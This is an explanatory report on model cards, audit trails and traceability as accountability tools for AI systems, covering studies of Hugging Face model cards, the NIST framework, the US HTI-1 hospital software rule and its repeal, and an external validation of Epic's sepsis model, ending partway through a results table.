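# Model Cards, Audit Trails and Traceability: What They Explain About AI Systems and Whether They Improve Accountability

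## What these records are and how they are meant to work

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Reading the code therefore reveals little about why the model produced a particular result. Model cards, audit trails and traceability mechanisms are records that organisations keep about such systems, partly to make up for this. Advocates present these records as a practical form of explainable AI, meaning methods and practices that let people understand why an AI system produced a result or behaved as it did. They also see the records as a way to show that an operator is following a safety framework, which may be a law, a sector standard or a company's own policy for managing risk.

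A model card is a short structured document in which a model's makers describe its purpose, data, test results and limits for other people. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that lets someone later reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says the trail should also be tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect later changes, and should include approvals and waivers alongside the technical events. Audit trails draw on logs, the raw entries that a running system writes automatically. If a log shows that version 4.2 of a model replaced version 4.1 at 2:10 a.m., the audit trail should also show who approved the change.

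Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the data, model version, settings, requirements and people behind it. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, sets a demanding standard for it in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). Kroll wants traceability to establish how a system worked, how people built it and for what purpose, so that the account explains why the system behaves as it does. Kroll drew software requirements from the uses of the word in AI principles and policy documents from around the world, compared those requirements with the tools that practitioners have, and found gaps in the tools.

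### Where the records come from

Accountants kept audit trails long before machine learning was a concern. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recounts that when companies began to automate their books in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Equity Funding fraud and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed American companies to build controls into their accounting software. Aviation contributed the flight recorder, which stores instrument readings and cockpit sound so that investigators can reconstruct a crash.

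Software engineers recognised the importance of requirements tracing by the early 1990s, according to *Pre-Requirement Specification Traceability*. Source traceability information, as the University of St Andrews' *Requirements traceability* calls it, links each requirement to the people who proposed it and their reasons. Links from requirements to the system design let engineers see what else a change will affect. Tracing is harder in machine learning because, as Raji and colleagues point out, developers often cannot establish where a large dataset came from or relate a model's weights (the numbers set during training) to any stated requirement.

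Between 2018 and 2020, several groups proposed ways to document datasets and AI systems. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which answer standard questions about how and why a dataset was assembled. Researchers at IBM proposed FactSheets, modelled on the declarations suppliers make about other products, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards. Gebru and Mitchell then joined Raji and colleagues in proposing an internal audit that would use such documents as evidence.

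In that proposal, a team of employees audits an AI product before launch, and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. The auditors first review what the product is for and whom it might harm. Next they identify and interview the people involved and start a failure analysis of the kind that aerospace engineers use. They then collect the documents, including a model card and a datasheet, and look for gaps. After testing the system, they discuss the results with the engineers, compare them with the company's stated principles and plan fixes. The audit leaves what the paper calls a "transparency trail". The proposal is partly modeled on the design history file, in which makers of medical devices must keep evidence of how they developed and checked a product.

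The paper illustrates the process with two invented clients, one of which wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training photographs belong to people aged 45 or under, which is a good reason to test the detector on older customers. Because the clients are invented, the examples cannot show whether an audit would ever stop a launch. Raji and colleagues also let auditors write missing documents themselves after the fact. This is realistic, but these documents are weaker evidence of what the developers knew at the time.

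### One missed alert

Suppose a hospital buys software that gives every patient on a ward an hourly risk score between 0 and 1. The software alerts a nurse when a score reaches 0.15. One night a patient with a serious infection scores 0.12, so no alert goes out, and by morning the patient is in intensive care. The hospital's safety office opens an inquiry.

The office can learn from the model card what the provider, the company that supplies the tool, tested it for, but the card contains nothing about the night in question. Perhaps the tests covered adults on general wards but not people recovering from surgery. If this patient had an operation the day before, the hospital was using the tool outside its tested range.

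The office needs the audit trail to see what happened that night. It shows that the score was 0.12 at two o'clock and that no alert was sent. The nurse would have received an alert under the old threshold of 0.10, but three weeks earlier the deployer (the organisation using the tool, here the hospital) had raised it to 0.15 because nurses were complaining of false alarms. The trail records the change, the reason for it and the committee that agreed to it.

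The office then traces the score back to the model version, the data the provider used to train that version, and the patient's inputs at two o'clock. One input, a blood test result, never arrived because someone had changed the laboratory's software two days before.

Ojewale and colleagues work through a similar fictional inquiry, into an assistant that drafts clinicians' notes at a health system where follow-up of abnormal results has worsened. Their investigators need the version and settings in use at each visit, the approvals for extending the tool beyond its first users, and a record of how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unedited. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explicitly includes users' behaviour in what traceability should cover. Records for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, need to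 cover more. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), on one such agent, adds the agent's use of memory and its calls to other software.

### Transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability, terms that people often use interchangeably. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its outputs in light of its purpose. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why".

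A system is auditable if it and the processes around it can be evaluated systematically and independently against standards fixed in advance. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, stress that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. An inspector with access to the hospital's logs could check whether the committee followed the rules for changing a threshold, even if patients could see nothing and no one could explain the score.

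Accountability means that an identifiable actor must answer to someone who can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kroll, 2020) divides it into levels. The lowest is accounting, which means keeping records that support outcomes. The next is responsibility, which ties actions to consequences for "people, not machines", followed by fidelity to the norms and values of the society around the system. Most of what vendors sell as accountability tooling belongs at the lowest level. A provider could publish a model card, explain every score and open its logs to inspectors, but there would be no accountability if nobody had to answer for a patient the system missed.

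### Looking inside the model

Other methods try to explain a result from the model's own workings. A common one uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to score each input's influence. It starts from the model's average output, adds this patient's inputs one at a time and measures how much each changes the output. Because the change depends on the order in which the inputs are added, the method averages over all possible orders. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output.

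If the average patient scores 0.05, the example patient's fast heart rate might add 0.12, age might subtract 0.01 and the missing blood test might subtract 0.04, for a score of 0.12. The safety office learns from these influence scores that the missing result lowered the patient's score, but not that the laboratory changed its software or that the committee moved the threshold.

The records show a missing input and a low score, but not that the missing input caused the low score. They also do not explain how the model's weights turned the inputs into 0.12, or why training produced a model that gives a lower score when the test is missing. One plausible reason is that doctors order the test mainly for patients who already worry them, so patients without it in the training data tended to be healthier. Records also cannot supply a reason that nobody wrote down. But they can make an explanation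 possible. With the exact version and inputs on file, an engineer can restore the missing result, run the model again and see whether the score crosses 0.15. This is probably the best reading of the claim that traceability "facilitates auditability as well as explainability", which PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics, repeats in its guidelines.

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that demanding explanations of how a system works internally is largely a mistake. Such explanations risk being "just-so" stories because they describe how the tool operated and ignore whether it was fit for its purpose. For example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed applicants repay their loans. An accurate account of that mechanism would not make clothing a sound basis for credit, and the model would fail a proper validation. Kroll would therefore have policy require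 operators to record their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for judging the system adequate.

This seems right for a regulator deciding whether hospitals should use the tool at all. It is less satisfying for the patient's family, who want to know about one score on one night, and explaining that score requires both approaches together. Even a hospital with both may not understand its systems as a whole. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, distinguishes between being able to reconstruct a system's decisions and having anyone who still understands what the whole system does as more AI-generated parts are added.

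### From a record to accountability

According to Ojewale and colleagues, accountability requires identifiable actors, ways to question them and hold them responsible, possible consequences, and records that make actions and justifications traceable. Put in order, these requirements give four steps by which a record could produce accountability.

1. Someone makes the record.
2. The record is accurate and intact.
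3. It reaches someone able to judge it.
4. Consequences follow.

A mechanism improves accountability only if all four hold, and the test is the same for a hospital, a car or an aircraft.

These records are not always made. One practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described colleagues pasting AI-generated text into their work without noting where it came from. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 products that developers use to release software or run models and agents. None recorded by default a digest covering the model version, instructions, tools and settings together. A digest is a short code that a computer calculates from content, and it changes whenever the content does. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 recorded version numbers, but someone can change the content without changing its version number. The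 survey covers only what the documentation describes, so a platform may record more than the survey found.

Records can be inaccurate even when no one has lied. Azarang describes a company whose release process approved an AI system based on 14 evidence records, all of which left the field identifying the tested system empty. The only remaining identifier named a slot that was identical for two different releases. The process included a blocking test and an evaluation suite, but none of its checks caught the problem. Tamper-evidence would not have helped, because it only protects a record from later changes, and these fields were blank from the start. The hospital would have the same problem if its card described version 4.1 while the ward was running 4.2.

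The people with access to an AI system tend not to be the people best placed to judge it. Raji and colleagues note that outside auditors can usually see only a model's outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Employees can see everything, but Verma and colleagues report that companies rarely share the results of internal audits and that outsiders do not regard these audits as independent. Producing more records does not solve the problem. Kroll advises producing evidence "where it is needed and to whom it is needed", and his slides include Borges's fable of an empire whose map grew as large as its territory and was useless.

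A record can lead to consequences such as a repair, a withdrawn product, compensation or a lost job. It can also block a release. Azarang uses "justifiability" to mean a check on whether the evidence available at the time supported a release, and argues that this differs from ordinary traceability because a release can fail it. Consequences can also fall on the wrong person. Kroll borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people whose role in an automated system is to take the blame when it fails. A trail that records every click by the night nurse but nothing about the threshold committee would make it easy to blame the nurse for a failure.

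### What the NIST framework asks of records

A safety framework can establish record-keeping as an expected practice. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, is a widely cited example. It divides risk management into four functions. The govern function covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities at every stage. The other three are map, which sets out the context and risks; measure, which assesses those risks; and manage, which acts on them.

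NIST sets out what it wants from records mainly under "accountable and transparent", one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The information should range from design decisions and training data to intended uses, and should include how decisions about deployment and later use were made, and by whom. NIST also encourages organisations to keep the provenance of training data and to support attributing a system's decisions to parts of that data. It wants the level of detail to suit the reader's role, and it tells organisations to weigh the cost and the need to protect proprietary information. Traceability is not itself one of the seven characteristics, although the framework covers much of its substance, so Ojewale and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that the framework identifies it as a core characteristic of trustworthy AI.

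A hospital and a provider that followed this advice would have most of what the safety office needed. But NIST's discussion of the characteristic doesn't set a log format, a retention period or a penalty. NIST also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. The framework therefore mainly helps organizations make records and get them to the right readers. Consequences have to come from a contract, a regulator or a court. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires logging for high-risk systems.

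NIST is also revising the framework. According to the current web version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence. The draft keeps the govern, map, measure and manage functions. A month earlier, NIST had published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI incidents with more than 400 participants. It lists evidence collection as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. In the hospital's case, clarifying responsibilities would include deciding whose job it was to notice that the blood tests had stopped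 arriving.

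## Model cards on Hugging Face

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018). The paper asked anyone releasing a trained model to publish a page or two on what it is for and how well it works for different people. At the time, users often discovered a model's systematic errors by using it. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later measured how poorly such systems worked for darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted people choosing a model to see problems like this before they deployed it.

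Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models and datasets, is the largest voluntary trial of model cards. The company adopted the term, published guidance and set up the site to display each model's README file (the introductory text in its folder) under the label "Model Card". But Bhat, Coursey and colleagues pointed out in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023) that nobody checks the contents when a developer publishes a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on the site, including 1,145,805 added in 2025.

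### The nine sections

The first section of the card, model details, lists who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and an address for questions. The next section, intended use, describes the tasks and users the developers had in mind and the uses they advise against. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing bad uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

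The factors section lists what might affect the model's performance, including groups of people, instruments (a face detector may work less well with a different camera lens) and conditions such as low light. Developers should list the factors they think matter, then the ones they actually tested, and explain any difference. This is useful because a developer with no test data on skin type has to say so.

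Developers use the metrics section to state how they measured performance and which threshold turns a score into a decision. The provider of the ward software described earlier would justify its alert threshold here. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to list several error rates and say which they cared about most, since people disagree about which errors matter most. A surveillance operator may worry most about missed faces, while the people under surveillance worry about false matches.

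Two sections describe the evaluation data and the training data. The evaluation data should be public, so that others can repeat the tests. If the training data is secret, the card need only give basic facts, such as how many examples came from each group. The quantitative analyses section gives the results, broken down by the factors. The ethical considerations section covers sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them. The last section, caveats and recommendations, covers anything else, such as a group missing from the tests.

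Methods for looking inside the model are optional in a model card, so a card can be complete without explaining any result. The model card proposal's list of readers includes people affected by a model, who might "use information in the card to pursue remedies", but the format gives them only an address for questions and comments.

### Why the results should be broken down by group

Suppose a model is right in 96.7% of cases for a group that makes up 90% of the test set, and in 80% of cases for the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 96.7% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 95%. A buyer who sees only that figure would expect one error in twenty for everybody. But in a test of 1,000 people, the model would make about 30 errors among the 900 people in the larger group and 20 among the 100 in the smaller group, whose error rate is about six times as high. If accuracy for the smaller group fell to 70%,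 overall accuracy would fall only to about 94%.

A breakdown is useful only if each group has enough data. With only 100 people in the smaller group, the 95% confidence interval around that 80% is roughly 72% to 88%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals alongside the results.

Other fields began to account for differences between groups of people after problems emerged. Car makers tested with male crash dummies until researchers found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring drug companies to report trial results by age, race and gender.

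Mitchell and colleagues also want model cards to report results for combinations of groups, citing a 1976 lawsuit to explain why. Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges disagreed because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women were excluded from both kinds of job. A table with one row for women and another for Black people would not have shown this.

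One of the proposal's two sample cards describes a smile detector, which the team tested on photographs of celebrities, comparing results by age and gender. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed real smiles more often in men than in women. According to the card, the test data had no labels for race or skin type, which were known sources of error in face analysis.

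The other sample card covers two versions of a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed, and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the developers might have caught the problem earlier if they had needed a card before launch. That is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote both sample cards themselves to illustrate the format, so the cards are not evidence that it catches errors in practice. They also acknowledge that a card's value depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they doubt that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

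### What developers wrote

In October 2022 Hugging Face held 74,970 models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of them, or about 43%. Popular models were much more likely to have one, and models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. The team then used an automated keyword search to identify the sections in each card.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
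|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly documented information they already had. Training settings are in their code, whereas an evaluation takes extra work and a list of limitations might put users off. Few model cards had a section on environmental impact, and Hugging Face's own model-building tools had generated about 85% of those sections, so they usually took developers no effort. The training and environmental impact sections were also the only ones becoming more common over time.

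The evaluation sections tended to report scores for the whole test set, largely omitting the results by group that were the main point of the 2019 format. Among the top 100 cards, about 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, compared with 11.6% across the site. A typical one was that the model was "not intended for production". This protects the developer but doesn't help users work out when the model will fail. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, who designed Hugging Face's card for datasets, had earlier raised a similar concern that authors would document a known harm to justify their work without trying to fix it.

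For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues read a random sample of 378 model cards from a July 2022 snapshot. They compared each section's title with its text, because a keyword search can't show whether a section contains anything useful. Model details appeared in 93.7% of the cards, training data in 57.7% and intended use in 52.4%. Only 6.9% had a section on metrics. Ethical considerations and caveats each appeared in one card (0.3%).

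Many of the sections were also empty. The team reports that 31% had an intended use heading with nothing under it. If that is a share of the whole sample, as the team's chart implies, only about a fifth of the cards had any text under that heading. In another 21.6%, the text under model details did not match the title.

The 0.3% figure for caveats is much lower than the 17.4% of cards in which Liang and colleagues found limitations. This is probably because the keyword program accepted any mention that fitted a topic, while Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sorted whole sections into the categories of the 2019 format. Both studies found that developers describe the model and how they trained it far more often than what might go wrong.

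Bhat and colleagues studied whether the label "Model Card" had made any difference. They assessed 132 documents from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub, using 22 yes-or-no questions drawn from the 2019 proposal. The documents included, for comparison, 30 GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards. Of all 132 documents, 32% described situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics at all. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements.

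On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as the READMEs that did not mention model cards. The GitHub authors and companies that chose to write a model card included more. This suggests that labelling a text box "model card" achieves little, and that the good cards came from people who already wanted to write one or whose employer required it.

The best card in the collection is Nvidia's for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images. It lists limits that a security company could act on: the model may miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden and anything in poor light. By contrast, one company's ethics section said only that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Leaving out this data makes the model harder to test by group. It also does not remove bias, because other data, such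 as a postcode, can stand in for race.

### Newer counts

The cards in a more recent sample look much fuller. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards in December 2025. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, and about 60% listed uses to avoid. Only about 20% mentioned interpretability. The paper claims that several important topics fell below 50%, but interpretability is the only one for which it gives such a figure. The bigger problem was that cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations without giving any detail.

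This is not good evidence of a steep improvement since 2022, because Mamirov and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 100 cards, and a sample of well-known models would look well documented in any year. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave information about bias.

The cards are also hard to compare with each other, although making comparison easier was one of their original aims. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage information and eight for the licence. Inconsistent names matter more now that people want software to read the cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* tested this by examining 97,940 AI bills of materials (machine-readable lists of what went into a model)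 generated from the site's pages. Their average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the quality of the model card had the strongest association with the total score.

Part of the problem is the format's age. Mitchell and colleagues designed their template for models with one job, such as detecting smiles. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that it has no dedicated place for the safety evaluations that matter for general-purpose models, which the leading laboratories report in much longer system cards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) leaves the writing to software. Its tool combines test results from many sources into one record per model and has been applied to 5,816 models. This could fill in missing evaluations where somebody has run the tests and published the results, but it can't produce results by group that nobody measured.

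### The cards against ethics guidelines

Counting sections shows whether developers followed the 2019 format, but not whether the format covers the right information. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) derived 43 requirements for documenting a model from 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation formats. They then checked ten Hugging Face cards. Earlier researchers had praised five of these cards, and the other five were for models trending in early 2025.

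The five praised cards together met 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards met 11. These totals are generous, because one card in a group of five was enough to meet a requirement. All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how to interpret the model's predictions, and on traceability they offered little beyond version numbers and dates. Only one reported an outside audit, and only one gave direct contact details for its developers. A Hugging Face page links each model to an account, but the account name may not identify a company or person who could answer for the model, which is probably the most serious gap for accountability.

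Ten cards are too few to say much about millions of models. The finding about the format is more reliable. By this count, the format covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, so a developer could fill in every section and still leave out more than half of them. Some of the missing items arguably do not belong on a model card, however. One is an explanation of how human oversight can override the model's predictions. The developer of a free model that anyone can download does not know what oversight a hospital or bank will set up, so the deployer has to provide that information.

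### An experiment with 42 popular models

Well-documented models and datasets are more popular. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least downloaded. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets and for 7.9% of those with no downloads. But a popular model may attract people willing to document it, or a well-staffed team may produce both better models and better cards.

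Liang and colleagues tested whether improving a model's card attracts more users. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models. All 42 were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the paper wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the following week. For comparison, they randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and did not change their cards.

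They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. To keep a few giant models from dominating, they divided each model's downloads by its own average beforehand. Downloads also rise and fall for reasons that have nothing to do with cards, so the team used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among the controls:

effect = (new cards, after − before) − (controls, after − before)

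If downloads of models with new cards went from 100 to 129 while the controls went from 100 to 105, the estimated effect would be 24 points and not 29. The paper writes this as a regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP

Here Y is a model's adjusted downloads, T is 1 for models with new cards and P is 1 for the weeks after the change. Y changes by β₂ for the controls and by β₂ + β₃ for the models with new cards, so β₃ is the effect of the card. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the new cards.

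In the batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29.0% with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), before subtracting any change in the controls. Downloads of the controls did not change significantly, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The batch of 26 models showed no effect. Downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and by 2.4% without. The simple average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, again before subtracting the controls.

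Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, because fewer people were downloading models. This isn't very convincing, since Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday should affect the controls too. The small sample, which they also mention, is a better explanation for the disagreement. Detailed cards may increase downloads, but somebody should repeat the experiment with many more models.

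Even a large and certain effect would show only that cards help with adoption. Download counts don't measure whether anyone read the limitations, chose a safer model or held the developer to a claim. An honest card can even lower the count while working as intended, because it should put off people whose use the model doesn't suit, such as a hospital that learns the model was never tested on surgical patients. The experiment does matter for incentives, because if good cards attract users, developers have a selfish reason to write them, at least as long as the contents are flattering.

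### Writing documentation

Cards might still help if writing one makes developers think. Bhat and colleagues tested this with DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which data scientists write code and notes together. DocML shows the sections of a model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns users about empty sections before they export the card. It also lets users link a section to the code it describes, which provides a limited form of traceability.

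Sixteen people who had shared a model before took part, and half of them, chosen at random, received the tool. All of them learned about the model card proposal beforehand. Each participant got a notebook with a poor, incomplete card that contradicted the notebook on the software libraries, the training settings and the description of the data. They spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and improving the card, then another 20 building a new model and updating the card to match.

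Three of the eight people who used DocML added ethical information, such as the model's use of race as an input, while nobody in the control group did. The control group mostly wrote about performance, and several of them scrolled through the notebook looking for the code that a section described. DocML users went straight to the code through links, and most of them kept the notebook and the card consistent as they made changes.

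The result on ethics is weaker than it sounds. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to DocML only at the end of the final task. Even if the tool made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that all three were in the DocML group. DocML also did not help people find mistakes. The DocML group corrected nine of the planted contradictions in total, and the control group corrected ten. The only person in the DocML group who corrected more than one was the participant who had barely used the tool.

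Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure shaped the results, that participants were still learning the tool and that an hour-long laboratory session cannot show long-term effects. They also could not properly test whether DocML nudges people towards model cards, because they had just reminded participants about them. The study does suggest that a well-timed prompt can broaden what a developer writes about, without making the rest of the card more accurate.

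Interviews help explain why developers need prompting to document their work. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from Gebru and colleagues' datasheets. Their existing approach to documentation was "largely ad hoc and myopic", and they wanted documentation that fitted into the tools they already used. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites another study in which developers documented ethical issues selectively.

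A language model could get round this reluctance by writing the card, and it would fill Hugging Face's empty sections with little effort, but developers would then not have to think about the question about race. Automation works well for version numbers and carbon figures, which already exist somewhere, but it is a poor fit for intended use and ethical considerations, because much of the value of those sections may lie in making the developer come up with an answer.

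### Reading documentation

Readers also have to notice what is in the documentation. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine learning engineers and students to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning a project. In the project, a chain of jewellery shops wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Everyone received the brief and 171 sample photographs, 71% of which showed men and 89% of which showed white people. Boyd also gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet, which mentioned that the data was heavily white and male and that the people photographed had not necessarily agreed to the use of their images.

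Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. As expected, the datasheet group did better, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in its favor about 15% of the time. The datasheet also revealed part of the answer, and the sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news.

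In interviews after the task, all eight participants who had no datasheet and had stayed silent about ethics mentioned an ethical problem, five of them only after Boyd asked directly about ethics. They could see the problems but had not raised them while planning the work. A datasheet probably helps more by reminding engineers of ethical problems at a useful time than by teaching them something new. It can only do this if they read it. One participant never read the datasheet and mentioned no ethical issue at any point, even when asked directly.

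One engineer skimmed the datasheet and joked that most of it did not matter for the task. The engineer then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, and the answer was no. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said, and began to think about privacy. Most Hugging Face cards would not include that question. The engineer's reaction is a good argument for requiring developers to answer such questions even when the answers are embarrassing.

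Another participant, an engineer, was somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed, reasoning that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". The engineer still read it critically and spent longer on the ethical problems than anyone else, but a busier reader might have felt reassured and not looked further.

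## The model card rule for United States hospital software, 2025 to 2026

Model cards on Hugging Face are voluntary. Since January 2025, however, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required developers of American hospital software to give users 31 items of information, known as source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply in certified health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, issued the rule. On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised another rule, HTI-5, which removes the requirement.

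Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a letter opposing the removal, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites federal figures showing that almost every acute care hospital outside the federal system uses certified software, as do roughly three in four office-based doctors. HTI-1 is therefore a good test of whether compulsory model cards work better than voluntary ones.

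ONC proposed the change in December 2025. According to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would end the "model card" requirements. The final rule still ends those requirements, but it removes only 14 criteria, which Landi (2026) describes in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* as a significant retreat from the proposal.

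ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after publication, except for three amendments that start on 1 January 2027. The Federal Register published it on 28 October, and a Government Accountability Office review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. The model card requirement will have lasted just under two years.

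### What developers had to disclose

HTI-1 applied to tools that use patterns learned from data to produce an output about a patient, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score. Earlier rules required developers to disclose a decision support tool's maker, funder, published basis and release date. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of the attributes that HTI-1 added, and the table below groups them with others that the California letter and Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describe.

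| Subject | What the developer had to state |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who built the tool, who paid for it, when it was released or revised |
| Purpose | Its output, intended patients and users, and uses outside its scope |
| Inputs | Whether it uses demographic data, social circumstances or health status |
| Development | The data used to train and test it |
| Testing | How it was validated and how well it performed |
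| Risks and upkeep | Known risks and limits, and plans for maintenance and monitoring |

Most of this resembles the 2019 model card format. The funder and the maintenance plan are useful additions. A hospital may want to know whether a drug company paid for a tool that recommends drugs, and a tool that worked well in 2020 may work badly after doctors change how they treat patients.

The software had to show users a plain-language description directly on the screen, or let them reach it by clicking down to it or following a link. The rule didn't require developers to show the attributes to patients or publish them for researchers. It also set no minimum standard of performance, so a developer could comply by disclosing that its tool performed badly. According to National Law Review, the rule was meant to give users enough information to decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate,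 valid, effective and safe.

Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep their risk practices and the attributes up to date. HTI-5 ends these duties too, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic reported in its documentation that the original model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

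In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and measured an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. With the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the results were roughly as follows.

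| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

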